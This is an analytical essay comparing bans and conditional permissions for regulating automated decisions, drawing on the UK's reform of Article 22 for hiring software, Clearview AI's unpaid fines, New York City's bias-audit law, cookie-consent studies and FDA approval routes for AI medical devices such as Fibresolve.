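Suppose a warehouse company receives 4,000 applications for 30 supervisor posts. Its software scores each CV and rejects the 3,600 applicants who score below 60 points. One applicant with eleven years' experience and a two-year gap in her career scores 54, and the software rejects her without any employee opening her application.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
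|---|---|---|
| What the employer must do first | Find an exception: in practice, contract or explicit consent | Find an ordinary legal ground and set up the safeguards |
| What the applicant can demand | With an exception: human intervention, a hearing for her views and a way to contest. Without one: a finding that the employer broke the law, and compensation for any damage | Information about the decision, human intervention, a hearing for her views and a way to contest, in every case |
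| What she must establish | That software alone rejected her | The same |
| What the employer must show | That the exception applied and that it offered the safeguards | That it had a legal ground and that the safeguards were in place |

In Lyon, a court could decide for or against the employer. The regulators' 2018 guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist. Reading 4,000 CVs at three minutes each would take one recruiter 200 hours, which is tedious but possible. Relying on consent would be no easier, because regulators doubt that job applicants can give it freely, and the employer would need another route for those who refuse.

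The employer in Leeds no longer needs to justify the rejection under one of a short list of exceptions. It can rely on its "legitimate interests", an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, if it can show that the processing is necessary for those interests and that the applicant's own interests don't outweigh them.

A Dutch case gives the applicant some help in showing that software alone rejected her. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The missing evidence counted against Uber, which held the records.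 A British court could, but need not, apply the same reasoning to Article 22A.

The rules differ once she has proved her point. In Lyon, the rejection is unlawful unless the employer can establish an exception, even if she never asked for a review. In Leeds, the rejection is lawful if the safeguards were in place. She can ask an employee to review the decision, but the employee may confirm her score of 54. Neither rule entitles her to an interview.

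### The same gate under both rules

Article 22 and Article 22C both apply only to "solely automated" decisions, so even after the UK's reform a firm could try to avoid the rules by having a person click "confirm", as the bank's clerk does. If a recruiter opens the software's list each morning and clicks "reject all", and a court accepts the click as human involvement, neither article applies.

The ICO's draft guidance tries to narrow the gap. According to Inside Privacy, it requires human involvement to be active rather than token, and the reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic and limits. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the design comes before any decision. But the draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a human has set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. An employer could argue that this exclusion covers a filter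 that rejects everyone without a forklift licence. It is much more doubtful that it covers a pass mark of 60, since software produced the score.

In the EU, *SCHUFA* closed off a workaround in which one firm supplies the score and another issues the refusal. The British articles have no express equivalent, although the duty to consider the role of profiling supports a similar approach. Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an official could have stepped in but never did.

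Much depends on which decisions count as "solely automated", because Article 22C covers only those. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support", and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. Its 2026 report on recruitment suggests that employers often use that label wrongly. In finance, the impact assessment classes only 2% of automated decision-making uses as fully autonomous. If courts took "solely automated" to mean fully autonomous, Article 22C would cover only that 2%.

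Still, the reform should give employers less reason to avoid the rules. An employer in Lyon with no exception saves up to 200 hours of reading by passing off the software's rejections as human ones. An employer in Leeds who did the same would save only the work of providing the safeguards. Reviews would take 18 hours if 2% of the 3,600 rejected applicants asked for one and each took 15 minutes. By Becker's reasoning, a much smaller chance of detection would deter the Leeds employer. The ICO's evidence on recruiters can't show whether this happens, because the ICO finished collecting it in January 2026, just before the new articles took effect.

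### What the applicant gains and loses

Much of the case for the change is that the old exceptions were too narrow. Few private firms could rely on legal authorisation, consent was unreliable, and it was unclear how strictly to interpret "necessary". A firm might therefore give up on automating, or add a nominal human and leave its applicants with no safeguards. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's note on the consultation, quotes the government's description of the new law as a "more permissive framework". Yet employers now owe information and a review to every applicant whom software alone rejects, even if those employers would never have qualified for an exception.

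This benefit depends on how employers behaved before. If the Leeds employer ignored the ban, the applicant gains, at least on paper. If it relied on the contract exception, she already had most of the same rights. If it had no exception and obeyed the ban, she loses, because a recruiter would have had to read her CV and now nobody has to unless she asks.

The right to ask for a review is a weaker protection than it sounds. In the example above, 72 people obtain a review and 3,528 do not. If the software marks down career gaps, which are more common among parents and people who have been ill, a reviewer might correct the result for a few of the 72, but the rule would still apply to everyone else. Under the ban, the employer had to have a justification before it rejected anyone. Now it is up to each applicant to notice the decision, understand it and find the time to dispute it, probably while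 applying for other jobs.

She has also lost the chance to refuse in advance, which the consent exception gave her. She still has the general right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and if she objects, the employer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But she would have to object before the software runs, and in this case it ran hours after she applied. A government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment found that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

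### Where both reforms stand

British employers have worked under the new articles for ten months without final guidance. The ICO consulted on its draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The old guidance, written for the repealed ban, remains available until the new version is ready, according to the draft's landing page. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

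A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, to help prepare the code, and accepted responses until 20 November. The Information Commission is replacing the ICO, so the final documents may be published under the new body's name.

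In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's rewording of Article 22 from the EU governments' first compromise text. The presidency's May text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still says, but only in its preamble, that an automated decision may be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, and that a firm should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no change to this passage. Negotiations still await Parliament's position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

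A preamble can't override an article, but courts use it to interpret one. If they followed this passage, the employer in Lyon could probably justify automated screening of its 4,000 CVs as contractually necessary, and its applicants would have much the same rights of review as those in Leeds. The EU would have kept its ban but moved most of the way to the British result by widening an exception, though the employer in Lyon would still have to prove that the exception applied.

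A less noticed part of the Omnibus could matter more to a rejected applicant. The Commission proposed to let organisations resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The explanation that the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet* depends on the right of access. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposals against four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence and that workers could have struggled to get the records they needed.

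The May draft is narrower than the Commission's proposal because the organisation must demonstrate that the person making the request had an abusive intention. But in June the presidency gave the governments an alternative under which "reasonable grounds to believe" in such an intention would be enough. The presidency warned that this lower burden of proof would affect people's rights and depart from the Court's latest case law.

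## Are bans and safeguards on personal data obeyed?

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the last eleven months of the British ban on solely automated decisions, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about how they used software to hire people. In *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, it concluded that many of these employers were probably letting software reject applicants on its own, though most of them thought they were not.

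The software scored CVs, written answers, psychometric games and interview transcripts, usually before any recruiter had spoken to the applicant. One company received around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gave a personality test to everyone who met the basic requirements. Employers told the ICO that the software only supported a human decision, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward.

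The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* in the ICO's report describes an employer whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. Managers are trained to review every score, but they read the green applications and only glance at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although green candidates in the same round get a human decision.

The ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers who believed they were not making automated decisions had not set up the safeguards Article 22 required for such decisions. Their privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or pointed to the vendor's policy. Many did have an ordinary procedure for contesting hiring decisions, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

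This evidence suggests that b, the breach rate, was high among employers that automated. It gives only the word "many", not a count, and the sample would not include employers that avoided automation because of the ban. While the law was changing, the ICO chose not to ask which exception employers relied on, so the exempt share, e, is also unknown. Some employers mentioned consent or a contract anyway, but the ICO thinks neither is likely to suit most recruitment. The ICO did not study what happened to applicants, so r, the harm that remains under safeguards, is unmeasured too.

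The employers volunteered, and the ICO says it did not audit or investigate them. Firms that expected trouble had a reason to decline, so actual compliance may be worse than the ICO found. But the ICO was looking for major employers that automate, and small firms may behave differently. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely. That is nearly four times the share of large businesses that reported any automated decision-making in 2024. The gap fits the ICO's finding that employers mislabel their systems, though the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

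An employer that thinks its software only gives advice will ignore the new British articles for the same reason it ignored the old one. In the model, the skip rate s then equals b. If half of all firms make this mistake, including half of the exempt ones, and e stays at 0.4 and r at 0.2, the ban leaves 0.54 of the harm and the permission leaves 0.60. The ban does slightly better only because some firms understand the law and don't automate their decisions. But a firm that discovers its mistake now has a cheaper remedy, because the ICO accepts the safeguards as an alternative to giving every candidate real human attention.

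### Clearview AI and the ban on biometric data

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. Misunderstanding doesn't explain its conduct. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify a person, with ten exceptions such as explicit consent. *60 miliard tváří*, by the Czech journalist Vlačihová, explains that a photograph becomes biometric data only when software extracts the measurements of the face, and that none of the exceptions fits Clearview.

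Five European regulators have fined Clearview AI. The table combines her list with the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, which covers the French case, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

| Country | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No challenge from Clearview |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | The regulator failed to deliver its decision to the company |
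| UK | 2022 | £7.5 million | Appeals, still running |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | No proof of compliance, so a further €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No objection from Clearview; up to €5.1 million more if it disobeys the stop order |

The EU fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, and no payment is publicly known. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, says that Clearview ignores the EU authorities, which have found no way to enforce their fines and bans. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where managers can face prison for some data protection offences. The Dutch decision put Clearview's database at more than 30 billion photographs, and by 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion.

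Clearview has contested its fine only in the UK. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal and sent the case back for a decision on the merits, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026.

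Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists the three issues in the appeal: whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign states takes it outside the UK GDPR. No judgment had appeared by early December. More than four years after the fine, no British court has ruled on whether Clearview broke the ban.

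Clearview broke the ban and also skipped the safeguards, so a conditional permission would probably have fared no better. The Dutch regulator found that the company had not told people about the processing and had not answered two requests for access, as the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) reports. These safeguards cost far less to carry out than deleting the database. Becker's condition suggests why Clearview disobeyed, since a fine that nobody can collect costs it nothing and its gain from disobeying is very large. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

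The ban has had more effect on Clearview's customers, whom European regulators can reach. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and in 2024 the company said it had no customers in the EU. If that is true, the ban has stopped sales there but has not removed European faces from the database.

In the model, Clearview counts as one firm with a breach rate of 100%. Nobody has counted the companies that dropped plans for a similar service because of Article 9, so the breach rate for the whole market, b, is unknown. The exempt share has not been measured either. The case provides no evidence about r, because Clearview did not carry out the safeguards.

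### New York's bias audits

New York City instead chose permission with safeguards for hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* says that Local Law 144 "prohibits" employers from using an automated employment decision tool "unless" they ensure a bias audit and give the required notices. Despite that wording, the law is in substance a conditional permission, because any employer can meet the conditions without prior official approval. An independent auditor must, within the past year, have compared how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

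That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students look for the audit reports and notices as job-seekers would. The sample was 391 employers drawn at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

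A missing audit does not prove a breach, however. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have received the audit and kept it private. It might have sent the notice by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't look. Some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

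Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, the only sign in the study of a firm changing its behaviour.

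Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising New York jobs, 14 had published an audit. The share of employers using covered tools that skipped this safeguard could therefore be anywhere from zero, if only those 14 used such tools, to 95%, if all 267 did.

Some evidence suggests that the true figure isn't near zero. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a good reason to do this. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The assumption that a firm gains little by skipping a safeguard is therefore wrong when the safeguard produces evidence against the firm.

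The published results look suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is lower than that. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

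Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In more than a year of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. They also showed that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown sex or race are counted. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex and the tool rejected all of them. If all 50 were women, the ratio for women would drop from 0.8 to 0.53.

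This bears on r, though nobody has measured it. The law doesn't require a tool to reach a particular ratio, so an employer can get a very poor audit result, publish it, notify every applicant and go on using the tool. Full compliance could therefore leave the discrimination unchanged, unless embarrassment or a lawsuit leads the employer to act. The law has conditions rather than exceptions, so the exempt share doesn't apply here, but an employer that defines itself out of scope has much the same freedom as an exempt one.

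The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some companies may account for several of the 17, so they can't be used to calculate the share of companies that broke the law. They do suggest that even employers who accepted that the law applied to them often fell short. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline to raise issues about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

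### Consent banners

EU and UK law generally requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing cookies that track them. Formally this is a ban with an exception for consent, but websites treat it more like a safeguard, because any of them can keep tracking visitors who click "accept" on a banner.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Of the 680 sites found using one of the five leading consent tools, only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers took from EU law: no pre-ticked boxes, refusal as easy as acceptance, and consent by a clear action. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

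In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to operate the cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and checked whether the cookies the sites then set matched the choices made. Among sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data from visitors who refused.

Both studies come close to measuring s, with figures of about 88% in the first and 65% in the second. The difference doesn't indicate progress, because the first study tested the design of the banner and the second tested whether the site respected the visitor's answer. If consent is treated as an exception instead, the banners inflate e, because many visitors "agreed" only because they could see no other option. Neither study measured the harm that tracking does to people who really did consent, so r is again unknown.

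### Does inspection capacity matter more than the default?

If regulators rarely investigate, firms may ignore bans and safeguards alike, and the choice between them would matter little. Regulators are stretched. The ICO received about 42,000 data protection complaints in the year to March 2025 and had roughly a thousand staff for all its work. In October 2025 it settled with the outsourcing company Capita for £14 million after first proposing a £45 million fine. *London calling*, the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary on the Clearview case, finds it unsurprising that the ICO now looks for settlements that avoid resource-intensive appeals like that one.

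In the EU, the privacy group noyb calculated from regulators' statistics that 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If a firm treated that as its chance of punishment, a fine would have to be about 77 times its gain to deter it. The real chance per violation is lower, because most violations never become a case. A few firms do receive large fines. In September 2025 the French regulator fined Google €325 million, partly over cookies, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, wholly over cookies.

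The best evidence for the capacity explanation also concerns cookies. In January 2025 the ICO announced that it would check the 1,000 most visited websites in the UK. It had already reviewed the first 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them. By December it reported that more than 95% of the 1,000 met its tests. The default had not changed, but the ICO was now checking sites. The checks may not explain all of the improvement, because there was no comparison group and Parliament had voted in June to raise the maximum fine for cookie breaches from £500,000 to the level of the UK GDPR.

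Checking worked there partly because a website shows its cookies to anyone who visits. The ICO could test 1,000 sites from its own offices, and all of them had British users to lose. To find out whether a manager really considered the red candidates, an inspector has to interview the manager or study how long each rejection took. More inspectors would help, but each could check far fewer firms than an inspector testing websites for cookies.

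A shortage of staff was only part of New York's problem. Its department reviewed 32 companies but missed most of what the Comptroller's auditors found, and according to DLA Piper it had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It also learned little from the public. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and they note that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Even reviewing every published audit in the city would miss the employers who published nothing. The department has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would let it test an employer's claim that the law doesn't apply.

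Regulators had no difficulty detecting Clearview's violations. Those in several countries investigated the company and reached similar conclusions, and the Dutch authority noted that it had knowingly carried on after the earlier sanctions. Doubling the regulators' budgets would have produced more decisions, but the company had no European office or assets for them to act against.

None of these cases shows the default changing while the regulator's capacity stays the same. The UK comes closest, because the same regulator now supervises the same employers under a new rule. But the ICO's report gives no count of breaches under the old rule, so it provides no baseline for later findings.

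## What does the approval of medical devices show?

European regulators pursued Clearview after it had built its database. Under US medical device law, a company may not sell a new pacemaker until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have this check in mind. The FDA also publishes its decisions and the recalls that follow, so researchers can count outcomes that nobody has counted for automated decisions.

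### How an unapproved device becomes unlawful

One section of the U.S. Code prohibits introducing an "adulterated" device into interstate commerce. Another counts a high-risk device as adulterated if it needs the FDA's approval and doesn't have it. A flawless pacemaker without approval is therefore as unlawful as a contaminated one, and the government need not show that it would hurt anyone.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. A new type of device starts in Class III, even if it looks harmless, and stays there until the FDA moves it. Congress didn't have to foresee software that diagnoses lung disease when it passed this scheme in 1976, because the law forbids each new type of device until an official has considered it.

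Premarket approval is the strictest exception to the ban, and most Class III devices need it. The maker must submit enough scientific evidence, including clinical studies, to assure the FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as "in effect, a private license", since it covers one applicant and one device.

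Most devices that need a review take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests often suffice. The predicate may itself have entered the market as equivalent to something older, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a product that nobody tested in a trial. Devices can also inherit faults from their predicates. Of 156 devices cleared this way that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021, 44.1% had relied on predicates with such a recall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*.

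Some Class III devices also use the 510(k) route, because the FDA never set a date by which certain types sold before 1976 would need approval. A 2009 audit, summarised in the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, found that the FDA received 342 such submissions between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228. In the same years it cleared 90% of the 13,199 submissions for lower-risk devices and approved 78% of the 217 original applications for premarket approval. High rates like these are normal for what German lawyers call a preventive prohibition, since makers who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

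Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for new types of device that pose low or moderate risk. The maker asks the FDA to move the device out of Class III. If the FDA agrees, it usually sets "special controls", such as required tests and labelling, which later devices of the same type must also meet. Competitors can then use the device as a predicate.

Most Class I and some Class II devices need no 510(k) clearance, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*, so their makers start selling on their own judgement. These exceptions still carry safeguards, because the makers have to register, list their products and follow basic rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

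### The European system

No EU agency licenses medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker must meet safety and performance requirements, assemble a technical file that includes a clinical evaluation, declare that the product conforms and attach the CE mark. For simple products such as ordinary bandages, this is a conditional permission, because the maker does it all alone and any outside check comes only afterwards.

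For riskier devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose disease, the maker also needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority appoints and supervises. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file. Selling these devices without the certificate is unlawful, so the EU also has something close to a ban with licences for them. The main difference is that the maker chooses and pays its notified body, so a strict one risks losing clients to a lenient rival.

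Such certification can fail, as it did with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. For years the company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system after audits announced in advance. By the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law had not generally required notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a breach. The 2017 regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

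The FDA also charges device makers fees, and these supplied $127 million of its device centre's $450 million budget in fiscal 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a maker that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its application to another agency.

### One AI tool from classification to update

Fibresolve is software from the Californian company IMVARIA that uses lung CT scans to predict whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Even specialists struggle to tell this scarring disease apart from some 200 others. When the scans are inconclusive, surgeons may remove a piece of lung for testing, which carries a risk of death. Doctors can consider Fibresolve's prediction before deciding on surgery.

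Fibresolve had no predicate when IMVARIA applied in June 2022, so the company used the De Novo route. According to its decision summary, the FDA put Fibresolve in Class II and created a new regulation for software of its type. The FDA granted the request on 12 January 2024, 562 days after receiving it, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*.

The main evidence came from 300 patients at two American centres, nearly all of whom had undergone surgery that helped settle the diagnosis. Figures in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) imply that version 1 recognised 34 of the 83 patients with the disease and raised a false alarm for 29 of the other 217. It missed more than half of the cases, but the thresholds set in advance required only a detection rate above 30% and a correct all-clear for more than 80% of patients without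 the disease. Presumably the required detection rate was low because the tool supplements a doctor's judgement.

Software makers want to keep improving their products, but a significant change to an authorised device has traditionally needed a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future changes in advance. The maker specifies what it may change and how it will develop and test each change. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the maker can then release a change without a new submission if it stays within the plan and passes the tests. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 28 of 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

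Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe Fibresolve's change control plan as part of the 2024 authorisation. But according to Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*, the FDA cleared a later 510(k) submission in November 2025, after a 130-day review, and authorised a change control plan with it. The company may therefore have needed a second review to get its current plan.

Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 recognised 37 of the 83 cases instead of 34 and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the plan didn't require an improvement, and a slightly worse version could pass. The new version had to meet the original thresholds, and the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage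 points or more in either measure. A ten-point drop from the original version's detection rate of 41% would mean missing about eight more of the 83 cases.

With such a plan, the FDA decides in advance what counts as good enough, and the company then runs the test and decides whether it has passed. This last step resembles an exception that a firm applies to itself, though on terms an official has set. Evidence from older devices gives some reason for caution. A study reported by MedTech Dive linked changes made to devices after premarket approval to a 28% higher risk of recall, even though the FDA had processed those changes individually.

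### What recalls reveal about the routes

If premarket approval, the stricter route, protects patients better, devices that took it should cause fewer serious problems. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve death or serious harm. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through premarket approval, and eight (7%) were exempt from review. They concluded that the process needed reform. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 13 of the 80 were Class III devices, which Congress had meant for the stricter route.

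An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective", according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* puts the number of submissions the FDA cleared between 1996 and 2009 at 48,402. Even if all 80 recalled devices were among them, they would make up less than 0.2%. Only about 1% of new device reviews used premarket approval, yet that route produced 19% of the serious recalls. Relative to the number of reviews, the strict route therefore looks far worse than the easy one.

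*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) measured recalls as a share of the devices that entered the market by each route. It followed every device that entered between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | Recalled at least once | Most serious kind of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

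Allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of a recall and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind. This isn't evidence that the strict review does harm. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill its owner than a faulty wheelchair, so the devices that must take the strict route would have more serious recalls under any rule. The FDA also watches them more closely after approval, which uncovers more faults. Isolating the effect of the review would require comparing similar devices under different requirements, which none of these studies does.

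AI-enabled devices allow something closer to such a comparison, because nearly all of them take the 510(k) route, some with clinical studies and some without. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024, in 182 recall events. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which may be partly because they are more widely used and more users notice more faults.

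Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for the 218 devices without a clinical performance study (17 recalls) and 2.6% for the 505 with one (13 recalls). It was 7.2% for the other 180, where the public documents didn't make clear whether there had been a study.

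The threefold gap shrinks after adjusting for other differences between devices. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (plausible range about 2% to 17%) and a 3.7% chance with one (about 1% to 13%). Whether a product included hardware mattered more. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. The evidence therefore suggests that clinical testing before sale prevents some recalls, but it does not show how many.

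Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since some only correct a label. A low recall rate also doesn't prove that a device helps patients. Of 1,357 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA, only three were tested for their effect on patients' outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### Where the ban stops

The ban covers only what the law calls a device. In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of that definition, including some that supports clinicians' decisions, as DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) notes. To qualify, decision-support software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, advise a health professional, and let her check the reasons so that she need not rely on it. Fibresolve doesn't qualify because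 it analyses scans, but a program that gave the same advice from a radiologist's written report might.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products without seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

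Under the FDA's earlier guidance, decision software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The software is still a device covered by the ban, but its maker can sell it without a review. This raises the exempt share e, and the FDA can do it without a vote in Congress. A later commissioner could reverse the policy just as easily.

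The FDA takes a similar approach to low-risk wellness products and keeps it in its 2026 guidance, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). Whether a product qualifies depends largely on what its maker claims for it. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, a fitness wristband company, that its band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Under the new guidance, a wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker intends the reading only for wellness and meets certain other conditions.

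This leaves room for scope avoidance, because changing a device's claims costs its maker far less than running a clinical study. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing focus on wellness and avoid specific diseases. But customers may not read the label closely, and a man with untreated high blood pressure who sees a normal reading on his wrist may put off seeing a doctor.

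How much protection is lost depends on the product. A pedometer that miscounts steps causes almost none of the harm assumed in the earlier model for an exempt firm without safeguards, so reviewing pedometers would waste effort, even with thousands on sale. The risk comes from products that the FDA puts in the same category as pedometers but that people use as medical instruments.

### After approval

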